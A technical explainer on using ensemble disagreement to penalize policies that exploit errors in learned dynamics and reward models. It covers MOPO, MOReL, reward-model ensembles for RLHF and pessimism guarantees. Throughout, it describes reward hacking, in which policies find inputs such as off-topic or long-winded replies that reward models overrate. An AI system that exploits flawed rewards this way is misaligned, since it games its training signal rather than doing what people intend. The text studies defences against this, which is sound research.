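# Ensemble disagreement as a penalty against exploiting learned models and rewards

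## What is an ensemble penalty, and what is it meant to prevent?

An ensemble penalty lowers a learned reward on inputs where several models trained for the same task disagree. Such penalties are used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns to get a high total reward. They are useful when the reward, or the simulated world in which the policy practises, comes from a trained model. Every such model is wrong on some inputs, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to settle on inputs where the errors raise its score. The penalty is meant to prevent this outcome, called overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

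The models together form an ensemble, and each of them is a member. The spread of the members' predictions on one input is their disagreement, which one can measure as a variance, a standard deviation or a largest difference. In its plainest form the penalized reward is

$$\tilde r(x) = r(x) - \lambda\,u(x),$$

where $r$ is the learned reward, $u$ is an estimate of the uncertainty at input $x$ (often the disagreement) and $\lambda$, the penalty weight, sets how much a unit of uncertainty costs. The method rests on a bet that separately trained models disagree where they are wrong.

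### Why the highest score is usually too high

Optimization can give misleading results even when a model has no systematic flaw. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for ordinary decision analysis in *The optimizer's curse*. If three alternatives are all worth zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one, then each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that alternative will expect 0.85 on average and receive zero. The gap arises because an alternative is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

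The general proof takes one line, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives it as an application of Jensen's inequality. Write $\hat r_i$ for the estimate of option $i$ and $r_i$ for its true value, with $\mathbb{E}[\hat r_i] = r_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat r_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[\hat r_i] \;=\; \max_i r_i .$$

The left side is the winner's average score, and the right side is the value of the best option, which is the most any choice can be worth. So the winner's score exceeds its true value on average, except when errors never affect the choice.

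The chosen option is overestimated more when the options are close in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recomputed the three-way example with true values that differ. At a separation of 1.0, the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average, not by 0.22 as the original article reported. At a separation of 3.0, the overestimate shrinks to 0.07. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that the overestimate also grows with the number of options, reaching about two standard deviations at 30. Both factors increase the overestimate in a policy search, which compares a huge number of candidates, many of them nearly tied.

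Real models also have errors that do not average out, and checks that look reassuring can miss them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this with a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, built so that no assignment policy could beat random placement. The standard procedure fits a model of employment outcomes, optimizes the placements against it and uses a model to estimate the improvement. It reported gains of around 60%. A variant that refits the model on resampled data also found large and stable gains. The paper attributes such results to small biases, which come from a model family that is too simple or from the regularization that keeps a flexible model from overfitting. The bias is slight on the historical data but can become large under a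 new policy, which changes the cases the model has to predict. The refitted models agreed with one another and were still wrong, so agreement within an ensemble does not guarantee that its predictions are right.

### A learned world and a learned judge

Ensemble penalties developed in two settings. The first is offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset with no further contact with the environment. The dataset consists of transitions, each containing a state, the action an earlier policy took, the reward, and the next state. One approach fits a dynamics model to these transitions, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) starts from states in the dataset, runs the policy in the dynamics model for a few steps, and trains the policy on the resulting simulated experience.

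A policy trained in a learned dynamics model can discover behaviour that nobody recorded, but the model grows less accurate as the policy moves away from the recorded data. A policy that can act in the real environment gets some correction, because when an action earns less reward than predicted, the result becomes new training data. Offline training lacks this correction, so Yu and colleagues train the policy on $r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action, $r$ is the reward, and $u$ is an estimate of the model's error. They prove that, with a suitable $\lambda$, the penalized return never exceeds the true return if $u$ is never smaller than the model's actual error.

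The second setting is the training of language models from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a reward model learns to give answers scores that fit those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

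Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an option that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula for predicted preferences uses only the differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant $C(x)$ to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Two ensemble members can predict identical preferences even though their scores differ by ten points. If one member's scores are far below the rest on some prompt, the minimum over the ensemble is just that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the scale with a small extra term in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

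A reward model can steer a language model in two ways. Best-of-n samples $n$ answers from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Policy-gradient training, commonly done with proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the language model itself in small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely. Both shift the distribution of answers, and researchers measure the shift as a KL divergence, which is the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n, the standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, which gives a KL divergence of only about 8.4. Although that looks small, the method still picks the highest of 12,500 estimates,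 so the selection effect applies in full.

In PPO training a KL penalty usually limits the movement. With $\pi$ for the current policy, $\pi_0$ for the starting one and $\beta$ for the price of movement, the reward for an answer becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} .$$

This penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not on whether the reward model is accurate there. It penalizes a real improvement as much as an exploit if the two are equally improbable under the starting policy. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the policy should move when the gain is trustworthy. An ensemble penalty is meant to distinguish trustworthy gains from exploits, and the two penalties can be used together.

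### How members come to differ

The standard ensemble of neural networks is a deep ensemble, which consists of several copies of the same network trained on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes this method and recommends five networks by default.

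An older method, the bootstrap, gives each member its own dataset, drawn with replacement from the original. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) train five dynamics models this way and use them to plan actions. The drawback is that each member misses some of the data. A resampled set of $N$ points contains on average only a fraction $1-(1-1/N)^N$ of the original points, about 63% for large $N$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse, and that random starts alone made the members varied enough.

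Networks trained on the same data from different random starts can learn different functions. Training constrains their predictions on and near the training examples, because bad predictions there raise the loss. Away from the examples, the loss does not directly constrain predictions, and many different functions fit the data about equally well. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) studied which of these functions training reaches. They trained image classifiers from several random starts and measured the share of images on which the finished networks' labels differed. Networks from different starts reached similar accuracy but made clearly different predictions. Snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions, and so did variants made by perturbing one finished network, even when the weights had moved a good distance. The gap in diversity between separately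 started networks and these snapshots and variants widened on harder problems and with more powerful networks.

Ensemble members may disagree on inputs far from the data, but they don't always, because their shared architecture and training examples can lead them all to extrapolate in the same direction. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that penalties that track a dynamics model's errors well can still assign high certainty to inputs far from the dataset. The members may agree on such inputs because they have all learned a regularity that still holds there or because they have all made the same mistake, and the spread looks the same in both cases.

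How similar the ensemble members are depends on how they are built. Coste and colleagues start all five reward models from the same pretrained language model, so the random seed affects only the order of the training examples and the small layer that outputs the score. Eisenstein and colleagues call this a finetune ensemble and compare it with a pretrain ensemble, whose members start from language models that were themselves pretrained with different seeds. Pretrain ensembles take far more compute, but their members vary more. Some ensembles of dynamics models save even more compute by sharing most of their layers, with several output heads on a common trunk. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) observes that this design makes the members' errors correlated.

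### Ignorance and noise

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different responses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would disappear with unlimited data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in what is being predicted, such as sensor noise or a die roll, and more data would not remove it. An optimizer can exploit epistemic uncertainty because the model may be wrong where it lacks data. If the model has correctly estimated the average of a noisy reward, the noise gives the policy no such error to exploit.

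An ensemble can in principle tell the two apart if each member predicts a distribution. Let member $m$ of $M$ predict a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. Treating the ensemble as an equal mixture, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do, one gets a total variance of

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right) - \mu_*^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{average predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

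where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. Suppose all five members predict a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. The total is 4, and all of it is noise. Now suppose that they predict means of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with a variance of 2. The total is again 4, but half of it is disagreement about where the answer lies. A penalty on the total treats the two inputs alike.

Published penalties for dynamics models differ on this point, as Lu and colleagues show in their comparison. Let $\Sigma_i$ be the noise covariance that member $i$ predicts and $\mu_i$ its predicted mean. Yu and colleagues penalize $\max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F$, the largest predicted noise of any member, which on its face does not measure disagreement. The MOReL algorithm of Kidambi and colleagues uses $\max_{i,j}\lVert \mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\rVert_2$, the largest difference between two members' predicted means. The plain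 ensemble standard deviation, the square root of the total above, combines predicted noise and disagreement. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that earlier work has interpreted the penalty as aleatoric, as epistemic, or as both. Predicted noise is also unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, where Chua and colleagues warn that a network's variance output takes arbitrary values.

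A third source of error is that the model family may be unable to represent the truth, however much data it gets. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* calls this model inadequacy and distinguishes it from uncertainty about the parameters. Of the three sources, the spread across ensemble members can estimate only parameter uncertainty, and only partly.

### Turning five scores into one

For reward models the choice of penalty becomes a choice of aggregation rule, the rule that turns the members' scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ into the one score that training or selection uses. The common ones are

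$$\text{mean: } \bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \text{median: } \operatorname{med}_i R_i, \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i R_i,$$

$$\text{mean minus disagreement: } \bar R - \lambda\, s \quad\text{or}\quad \bar R - \lambda\, s^2, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 .$$

The mean contains no penalty. It divides one member's error by $k$, so a large enough error can still distort the score. The minimum has no weight to tune, and it overestimates an answer only if every member does. But it is pessimistic. With five members whose errors are independent and normal, it lies on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the truth, even for answers that deserve their score. Coste and colleagues caution that such conservatism can reduce performance. Their own penalized rule subtracts the variance, while Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation. Doubling all scores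 doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a weight that works for the variance on one reward scale will not work on another.

To illustrate the rules with an invented example, suppose five reward models score three answers to a prompt. The true values are 1.0 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.5 for C. Four members score A and B about right, but the third member gives B a 5.0. All five give C a high score. The last column uses the standard deviation with $\lambda = 1$.

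| Answer | True value | Scores of the five members | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 5.0, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.55 |
| C | −0.5 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.94 |

The mean ranks B above A, 1.3 to 1.0, because one member's high score outweighs the lower scores of the other four. The median, the minimum and the penalized mean all correctly rank A above B. The penalty weight hardly needs tuning here, since any $\lambda$ above about 0.17 puts A ahead.

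Answer C is the worst of the three, but it ranks first under every rule. Each ensemble member scores C exactly one point higher than A, so the members disagree equally about both answers, and C stays one point ahead of A at any penalty weight $\lambda$.

B shows an individual error, the part of a member's error that the other members don't share. C shows a shared error, the part that all members have in common on the same input. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the error of member $j$ as $e_j = c + u_j$, with $c$ shared and $u_j$ individual. Measuring spread means subtracting the ensemble mean from each score, which cancels $c$, so no calculation on the remaining differences can recover the shared error. The shared error can't be identified from the scores alone either, because five members that correctly scored an excellent answer would produce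 the same numbers as C.

Both patterns occur in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues show two outputs from language models they trained to be helpful assistants. One is an off-topic reply that a single reward model rated well and the ensemble could mark down. The other is a long-winded reply that failed to answer the user, yet every member of the ensemble rated it positively. The value of an ensemble penalty depends on how often each kind of error occurs among the answers that optimization reaches, which a test on ordinary held-out data may not reflect. After the penalty pushes answers like B down the ranking, answers like C remain at the top, and the harm they do depends on how hard the optimizer searches for them.

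## When does subtracting an uncertainty estimate guarantee a good policy?

Yu and colleagues proved that, in offline reinforcement learning, subtracting an uncertainty estimate guarantees a good policy when the estimate is at least as large as the model's error. Let $T$ be the true dynamics, which give the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat T$ be the learned dynamics model. Assume for now that the designer knows the reward function $r(s,a)$. If the reward is also learned, one can treat it as an extra coordinate of the next state, and the uncertainty estimate then has to cover errors in the reward too.

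A policy $\pi$ earns the return

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The designer cares about $\eta(\pi)$, but simulation gives $\hat\eta(\pi)$, the return of the same policy in the learned model.

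The proof also needs the occupancy measure, which records how much time the policy spends on each state-action pair, discounted in the same way:

$$\hat\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The hat means the probabilities come from running the policy in the learned model. The entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so they are discounted visit counts, not probabilities. The return in the model is each pair's reward times its count, summed over all pairs, $\hat\eta(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\hat\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. For continuous states, an integral replaces the sum.

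### From one wrong step to a wrong return

A small error in one predicted step can send a simulated run somewhere quite different, so it is not obvious how errors in $\hat T$ add up. The telescoping lemma gives an exact answer. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the true return from state $s$ onwards, and define

$$G^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

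This is the amount by which the model overrates the next state, measured in true value. The lemma states that

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi) = \gamma\sum_{s,a}\hat\rho_\pi(s,a)\,G^\pi(s,a).$$

To prove the lemma, let $W_j$ be the return from running the policy in the learned model for $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on. $W_0$ is the true return, and as $j$ grows $W_j$ approaches the return in the model. The runs for $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ only in how the transition out of state $s_j$ is drawn, from $T$ in the first and from $\hat T$ in the second, so $W_{j+1}-W_j = \gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}[G^\pi(s_j,a_j)]$. Summing these differences over all $j$ cancels every intermediate term and gives the lemma.

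In the lemma, a model error matters only at state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model, and only to the extent that the error changes the value of the next state. If the model predicts the wrong next state but that state has the same value as the right one, $G^\pi$ is zero.

### A penalty at least as large as the error

Nobody can compute $G^\pi$ offline, because it depends on the true dynamics and the true values. Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, $|G^\pi(s,a)| \le c\, d\big(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\big)$, where $c$ is a constant and $d$ is a distance between two distributions, for which they offer several choices.

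One is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a fraction $D$ of the probability from some next states to others can change the average value by at most $D$ times the gap between the highest and lowest values, so $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The paper states the same constant for rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, but the gap is then twice as wide, so the constant should be $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

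The other main choice assumes that the value function is smooth, changing by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance between states. Then $c = L_v$, and $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. When the model and the environment are both deterministic, this is the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. Yu and colleagues prefer total variation because they generally can't verify the smoothness assumption in their setting.

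An uncertainty estimate $u$ is an admissible error estimator if

$$d\big(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a)\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Set $\lambda = \gamma c$ and subtract $\lambda u$ from the reward. The lemma, the bound on $G^\pi$ and admissibility then give

$$\eta(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\hat\rho_\pi\,(r-\gamma G^\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_{s,a}\hat\rho_\pi\,(r-\lambda u) = \tilde\eta(\pi).$$

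The left side is the true return. The right side is the penalized return $\tilde\eta(\pi)$, which the designer can compute from the model and $u$ without interacting with the real environment. The inequality holds for every policy, including one that an optimizer found by searching for weaknesses in the model.

### What the theorem promises

A lower bound on its own doesn't make the chosen policy good, since a bound of minus a million is also a lower bound. The main theorem therefore compares the learned policy with every alternative. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalized return, and let $\epsilon_u(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\hat\rho_\pi(s,a)\,u(s,a)$ be the discounted total of the uncertainty that a policy meets in the model. Then

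$$\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_\pi\big\{\eta(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}.$$

The proof is a chain of four steps that holds for any rival policy $\pi$:

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde\eta(\pi)\;=\;\hat\eta(\pi)-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)\;\ge\;\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first step applies the lower bound to the learned policy. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized return. The third writes out the penalty on the rival policy $\pi$. The fourth uses the lemma again, since the model may underestimate the rival's return by as much as $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty lowers the rival's return by $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ and the model's error may lower it by as much again.

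The model learned from the transitions of the policy that collected the data, so $\epsilon_u$ should be small for that policy, and the learned policy should do about as well or better. When the rival is the best possible policy, the guarantee bounds how far the learned policy falls short of it, and this shortfall is small if the best policy stays where the model is accurate. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much risk to accept, because the supremum covers every trade-off between return and uncertainty.

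Admissibility alone is easy to achieve, because total variation distance never exceeds 1 and so $u=1$ everywhere is admissible. But subtracting the same amount from every reward lowers all policies' returns equally and does not change their ranking. To be useful, $u$ must be large where the model is wrong and small along at least one good policy.

### How large the theoretical penalty is

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant $c$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 99 per unit of total variation distance. An error of 0.01 on a single state-action pair therefore carries a penalty of 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for one step.

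The deduction grows again over a full run because the visit counts add up to 100. If a good policy meets an uncertainty of $u$ at every step, the guaranteed return is that policy's return, which is at most 100, minus $2\times 99\times 100\times u = 19{,}800\,u$. The deduction is about 20 at $u=0.001$ and exceeds 100 above roughly $u=0.005$, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The total variation guarantee is empty in deterministic environments, including the physics simulators in which researchers usually test these methods. The dynamics model of Yu and colleagues outputs a normal distribution, which gives zero probability to any single point. Its total variation distance from a deterministic outcome is therefore 1, however close the prediction, so no estimate below 1 is admissible. The Wasserstein version still works in these environments, but it depends on the smoothness constant $L_v$,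 which nobody can check.

Yu and colleagues used far smaller weights in their experiments. Across the twelve simulated robot datasets listed in their appendix, $\lambda$ runs from 0.5 to 5, and it is 1 on eight of them. The theorem's weight is at least 20 times larger, but it isn't directly comparable with theirs, because the $u$ they used is not a total variation distance and the rewards are not confined to the range from 0 to 1. They treat $\lambda$ as a setting for the user to choose, larger if $u$ underestimates the true error and smaller if it overestimates it. They chose their weights by searching over a few values, not from the theorem, and reported those with the best final performance. A designer with only a fixed dataset couldn't run that search, since it requires knowing how well each finished policy does in the real environment.

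### Stopping the episode instead of charging for it

The same year, *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) proposed a hard cut-off. The algorithm divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between $\hat T$ and $T$ is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$ there. On known pairs the simulated run continues with the ordinary reward. An unknown pair sends the run to an artificial state called HALT, which it never leaves and where every step brings a reward of $-\kappa$. The theory sets $\kappa$ to $R_{\max}$, the largest absolute value of the reward, so HALT is worth $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the lowest possible return. Because the run never leaves HALT, the policy cannot benefit from any gain the model predicts beyond an unknown pair.

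Write $\eta_p(\pi)$ for the return in this pessimistic model. If the starting states are known exactly, Kidambi and colleagues' theorem gives

$$\eta_p(\pi)\;\le\;\eta(\pi)+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha .$$

This is only an approximate lower bound. MOReL does not penalize errors on known state-action pairs, so they can accumulate, and the last term accounts for this. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that term is again $19{,}800\,\alpha$, while returns range from $-100$ to 100.

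For the quality of the learned policy, the theorem implies that a perfect planner falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,\tau}\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps before $\pi^*$ first reaches an unknown pair. If it never does, the second term is zero. If it does so after 500 steps, the term is about 1.3, and after 100 steps it is about 73.

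No algorithm can remove the dependence on what the data cover. Kidambi and colleagues prove this with a chain of states in which only the last state gives a reward and only one of three actions in each state is right. The dataset covers only the first few moves and the last state, so any policy learned from it has to guess the right actions in between. At a discount factor of 0.99, the chain is about 46 steps long, and a policy that starts at the beginning needs at least 10,000 steps on average to reach the end. When the dataset is large, the unavoidable loss in the worst case matches MOReL's bound up to a logarithmic factor.

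The practical version of MOReL uses an ensemble of four dynamics models in place of the guarantee. It computes the models' disagreement on every state-action pair in the dataset, then sets a threshold some number of standard deviations above the mean. If disagreement exceeds the threshold during a simulated run, the run ends with a large negative reward.

Kidambi and colleagues checked whether the pessimistic return stays below the true one on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They set the threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset, and ended the run without an extra negative reward. Rewards in this task are mostly positive, so ending early already lowers the return.

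| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the data | Return in the pessimistic model | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1.0 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5.0 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No cut-off | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The pessimistic return is a lower bound on the true return for threshold multiples up to 1.0. It exceeds the true return by about 220 at a multiple of 5.0, and by about 850 with no threshold. The policy does best at 1.0, where the bound only just holds. One task is weak evidence for where the threshold should lie in general, and the dataset alone isn't enough to determine it. Kidambi and colleagues recommend more pessimism when the pessimistic return is well above the true one, but checking this requires running the policy in the actual environment, which is how they set their own parameters.

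A soft penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the uncertainty, so a policy can cross a short uncertain stretch if the reward beyond it is high enough. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage over ending the run, but a sufficiently inflated prediction can also outweigh the penalty. A hard cut-off stops the policy at the threshold however high the prediction is, but it applies no penalty below the threshold. It also makes the reward change abruptly, and Kidambi and colleagues report that a strict threshold can make policy optimization slow or noisy.

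*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses both designs, truncation and a negative bonus, and proves a performance guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. It ends a simulated run when a learned score marks the predicted next state as implausible, and otherwise subtracts a multiple of the spread in the ensemble members' estimates of future return. Its performance bound has separate terms for errors inside the trusted region and for the risk of stopping too early.

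### Where the guarantee breaks

A one-step decision shows what admissibility does. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and there are two actions. The model correctly predicts a reward of 1 for the familiar action, with $u=0.1$. It predicts 3 for the novel action, whose true reward is 0.

| | Predicted reward | True reward | $u$ | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Novel action, admissible estimate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
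| Novel action, members agree | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

The error on the novel action is 3, so an admissible $u$ must be at least 3 there. The novel action's penalized reward is then at most 0, so the policy picks the familiar action and earns 1. The theorem's lower bound is 0.8, the familiar action's true reward minus twice its uncertainty.

Now suppose that all ensemble members make nearly the same mistake, so their disagreement gives $u=0.3$. The novel action then scores 2.7, so the policy chooses it and earns 0. The theorem's assumption fails here, so its guarantee of 0.8 no longer applies. A hard cut-off helps only if the threshold happens to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ above 10 would also work, because the familiar action would then score higher.

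The example also shows that a penalty can work well without being admissible, since any $u$ above 2.1 for the novel action leads to the right choice. The general proof uses admissibility only at its first and last steps, for the learned policy and for its rival, and in both places the total penalty along the run only has to cover the total error. This weaker condition is still hard to meet for the learned policy, because the optimizer chooses that policy for its high penalized return. The optimizer's curse therefore applies again, this time to the prediction minus the penalty, and among policies of similar true return the optimizer will favour those for which $u$ is too small.

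Nothing about an ensemble establishes admissibility. Let $f_i$ and $f_j$ be the next states that two members predict, and $f$ the actual one. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert\;\le\;\lVert f_i-f\rVert+\lVert f_j-f\rVert .$$

If two members' predictions differ, at least one of them is wrong by at least half the difference. Disagreement therefore gives a lower bound on the largest error in the ensemble, but the theorem requires an upper bound. When members agree, this lower bound gives no information about how wrong they are.

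Yu and colleagues use the largest predicted noise instead of disagreement, but this estimator isn't known to be admissible either. They write that it "lacks theoretical guarantees" and that designing one with strong guarantees is outside the scope of their work. Their training procedure also departs from the theorem, which concerns complete runs in the learned model and a policy that is optimal there. In the benchmark experiments, the simulated runs last only one or five steps, and 5% of each training batch consists of real transitions.

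The theory behind both methods requires the distance between the true and predicted dynamics, which nobody can compute without the true dynamics. Lu and colleagues criticize both methods for using a heuristic instead. Both algorithms still did well on standard benchmarks, which suggests that the heuristics track the error on many of the inputs that matter. But a heuristic can rank errors correctly and still be far too small to guarantee a good policy.

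### The same argument for rewards learned from preferences

For a reward model, the uncertainty is about the score, not the next state. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a guarantee for this case that doesn't need an oracle for $u$. It derives the uncertainty from the comparisons, but it makes strong assumptions about the reward.

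They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$. The feature vector $\phi$ might be what remains of a pretrained language model after one removes its last layer. They also assume that people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting the weights to $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood gives an estimate $\hat\theta$. Its precision depends on the matrix

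$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi_1^i-\phi_0^i\big)\big(\phi_1^i-\phi_0^i\big)^{\top},$$

where $\phi_0^i$ and $\phi_1^i$ are the features of the two answers in comparison $i$. Zhu and colleagues show that, with high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$. It is narrow in directions in which the compared answers differed a lot and wide in directions in which they hardly differed.

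The pessimistic method rates each policy by the worst weights in the ellipsoid. Let $z_\pi$ be the average features of the policy's answers minus those of a fixed reference, which one can subtract because only differences between scores matter. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, the worst case is

$$\min_\theta\;\theta^\top z_\pi=\hat\theta^\top z_\pi-w\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_\pi}.$$

This is again an estimate minus an uncertainty, with the width $w$ as the penalty weight. Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with entries 1 for length and 0.01 for accuracy. The penalty is $w$ for a policy whose answers are one unit longer than the reference, and $10w$ for one whose answers are one unit more accurate, because the comparisons contained so little variation in accuracy.

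The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

$$w\,\sqrt{z_{\pi^*}^\top\Sigma^{-1}z_{\pi^*}}.$$

As in the theorem for dynamics models, the loss depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four actions in which maximizing the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one, while the pessimistic policy's loss goes to zero as the number grows.

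The width can be large here too, because it contains the factor $2+e^{b}+e^{-b}$, where $b$ is the largest absolute value a reward can have. The factor is about 5 for $b=1$ and about 150 for $b=5$. It grows because when people nearly always prefer one answer to the other, their choices carry little information about how much better it is.

An ensemble of reward models is like a few points from such a set, and taking the minimum over the ensemble is like taking the minimum over the ellipsoid. But training five networks doesn't give a probability that the true reward lies within their range. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly when the reward is a neural network. They point to heuristics instead, such as keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does.

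The ellipsoid contains only rewards that the chosen features can express. If people care whether a claim is true and no feature records this, the true reward lies outside the set, and the worst case within the set is no longer a lower bound. More comparisons would then shrink the ellipsoid around the wrong reward. Biased choices cause the same problem. If raters consistently prefer longer answers, $\theta^*$ includes that preference, and the guarantee applies to that reward even if the designers wanted raters to judge something else.

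## Does ensemble disagreement catch the errors that policies exploit in offline reinforcement learning?

An ensemble penalty can work without a guarantee if disagreement is large where a policy would otherwise exploit the model. Researchers can test this by training policies with and without the penalty and comparing their rewards in the real environment. If the "real" environment is itself a simulator that can be set to any state, they can also compare the penalty with the model's actual error on each transition. Both kinds of evidence favour the penalties. But in the most careful test, the link between disagreement and error weakened on one of the two simulated robots for transitions that exploiting policies had found.

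### Ensembles without a penalty

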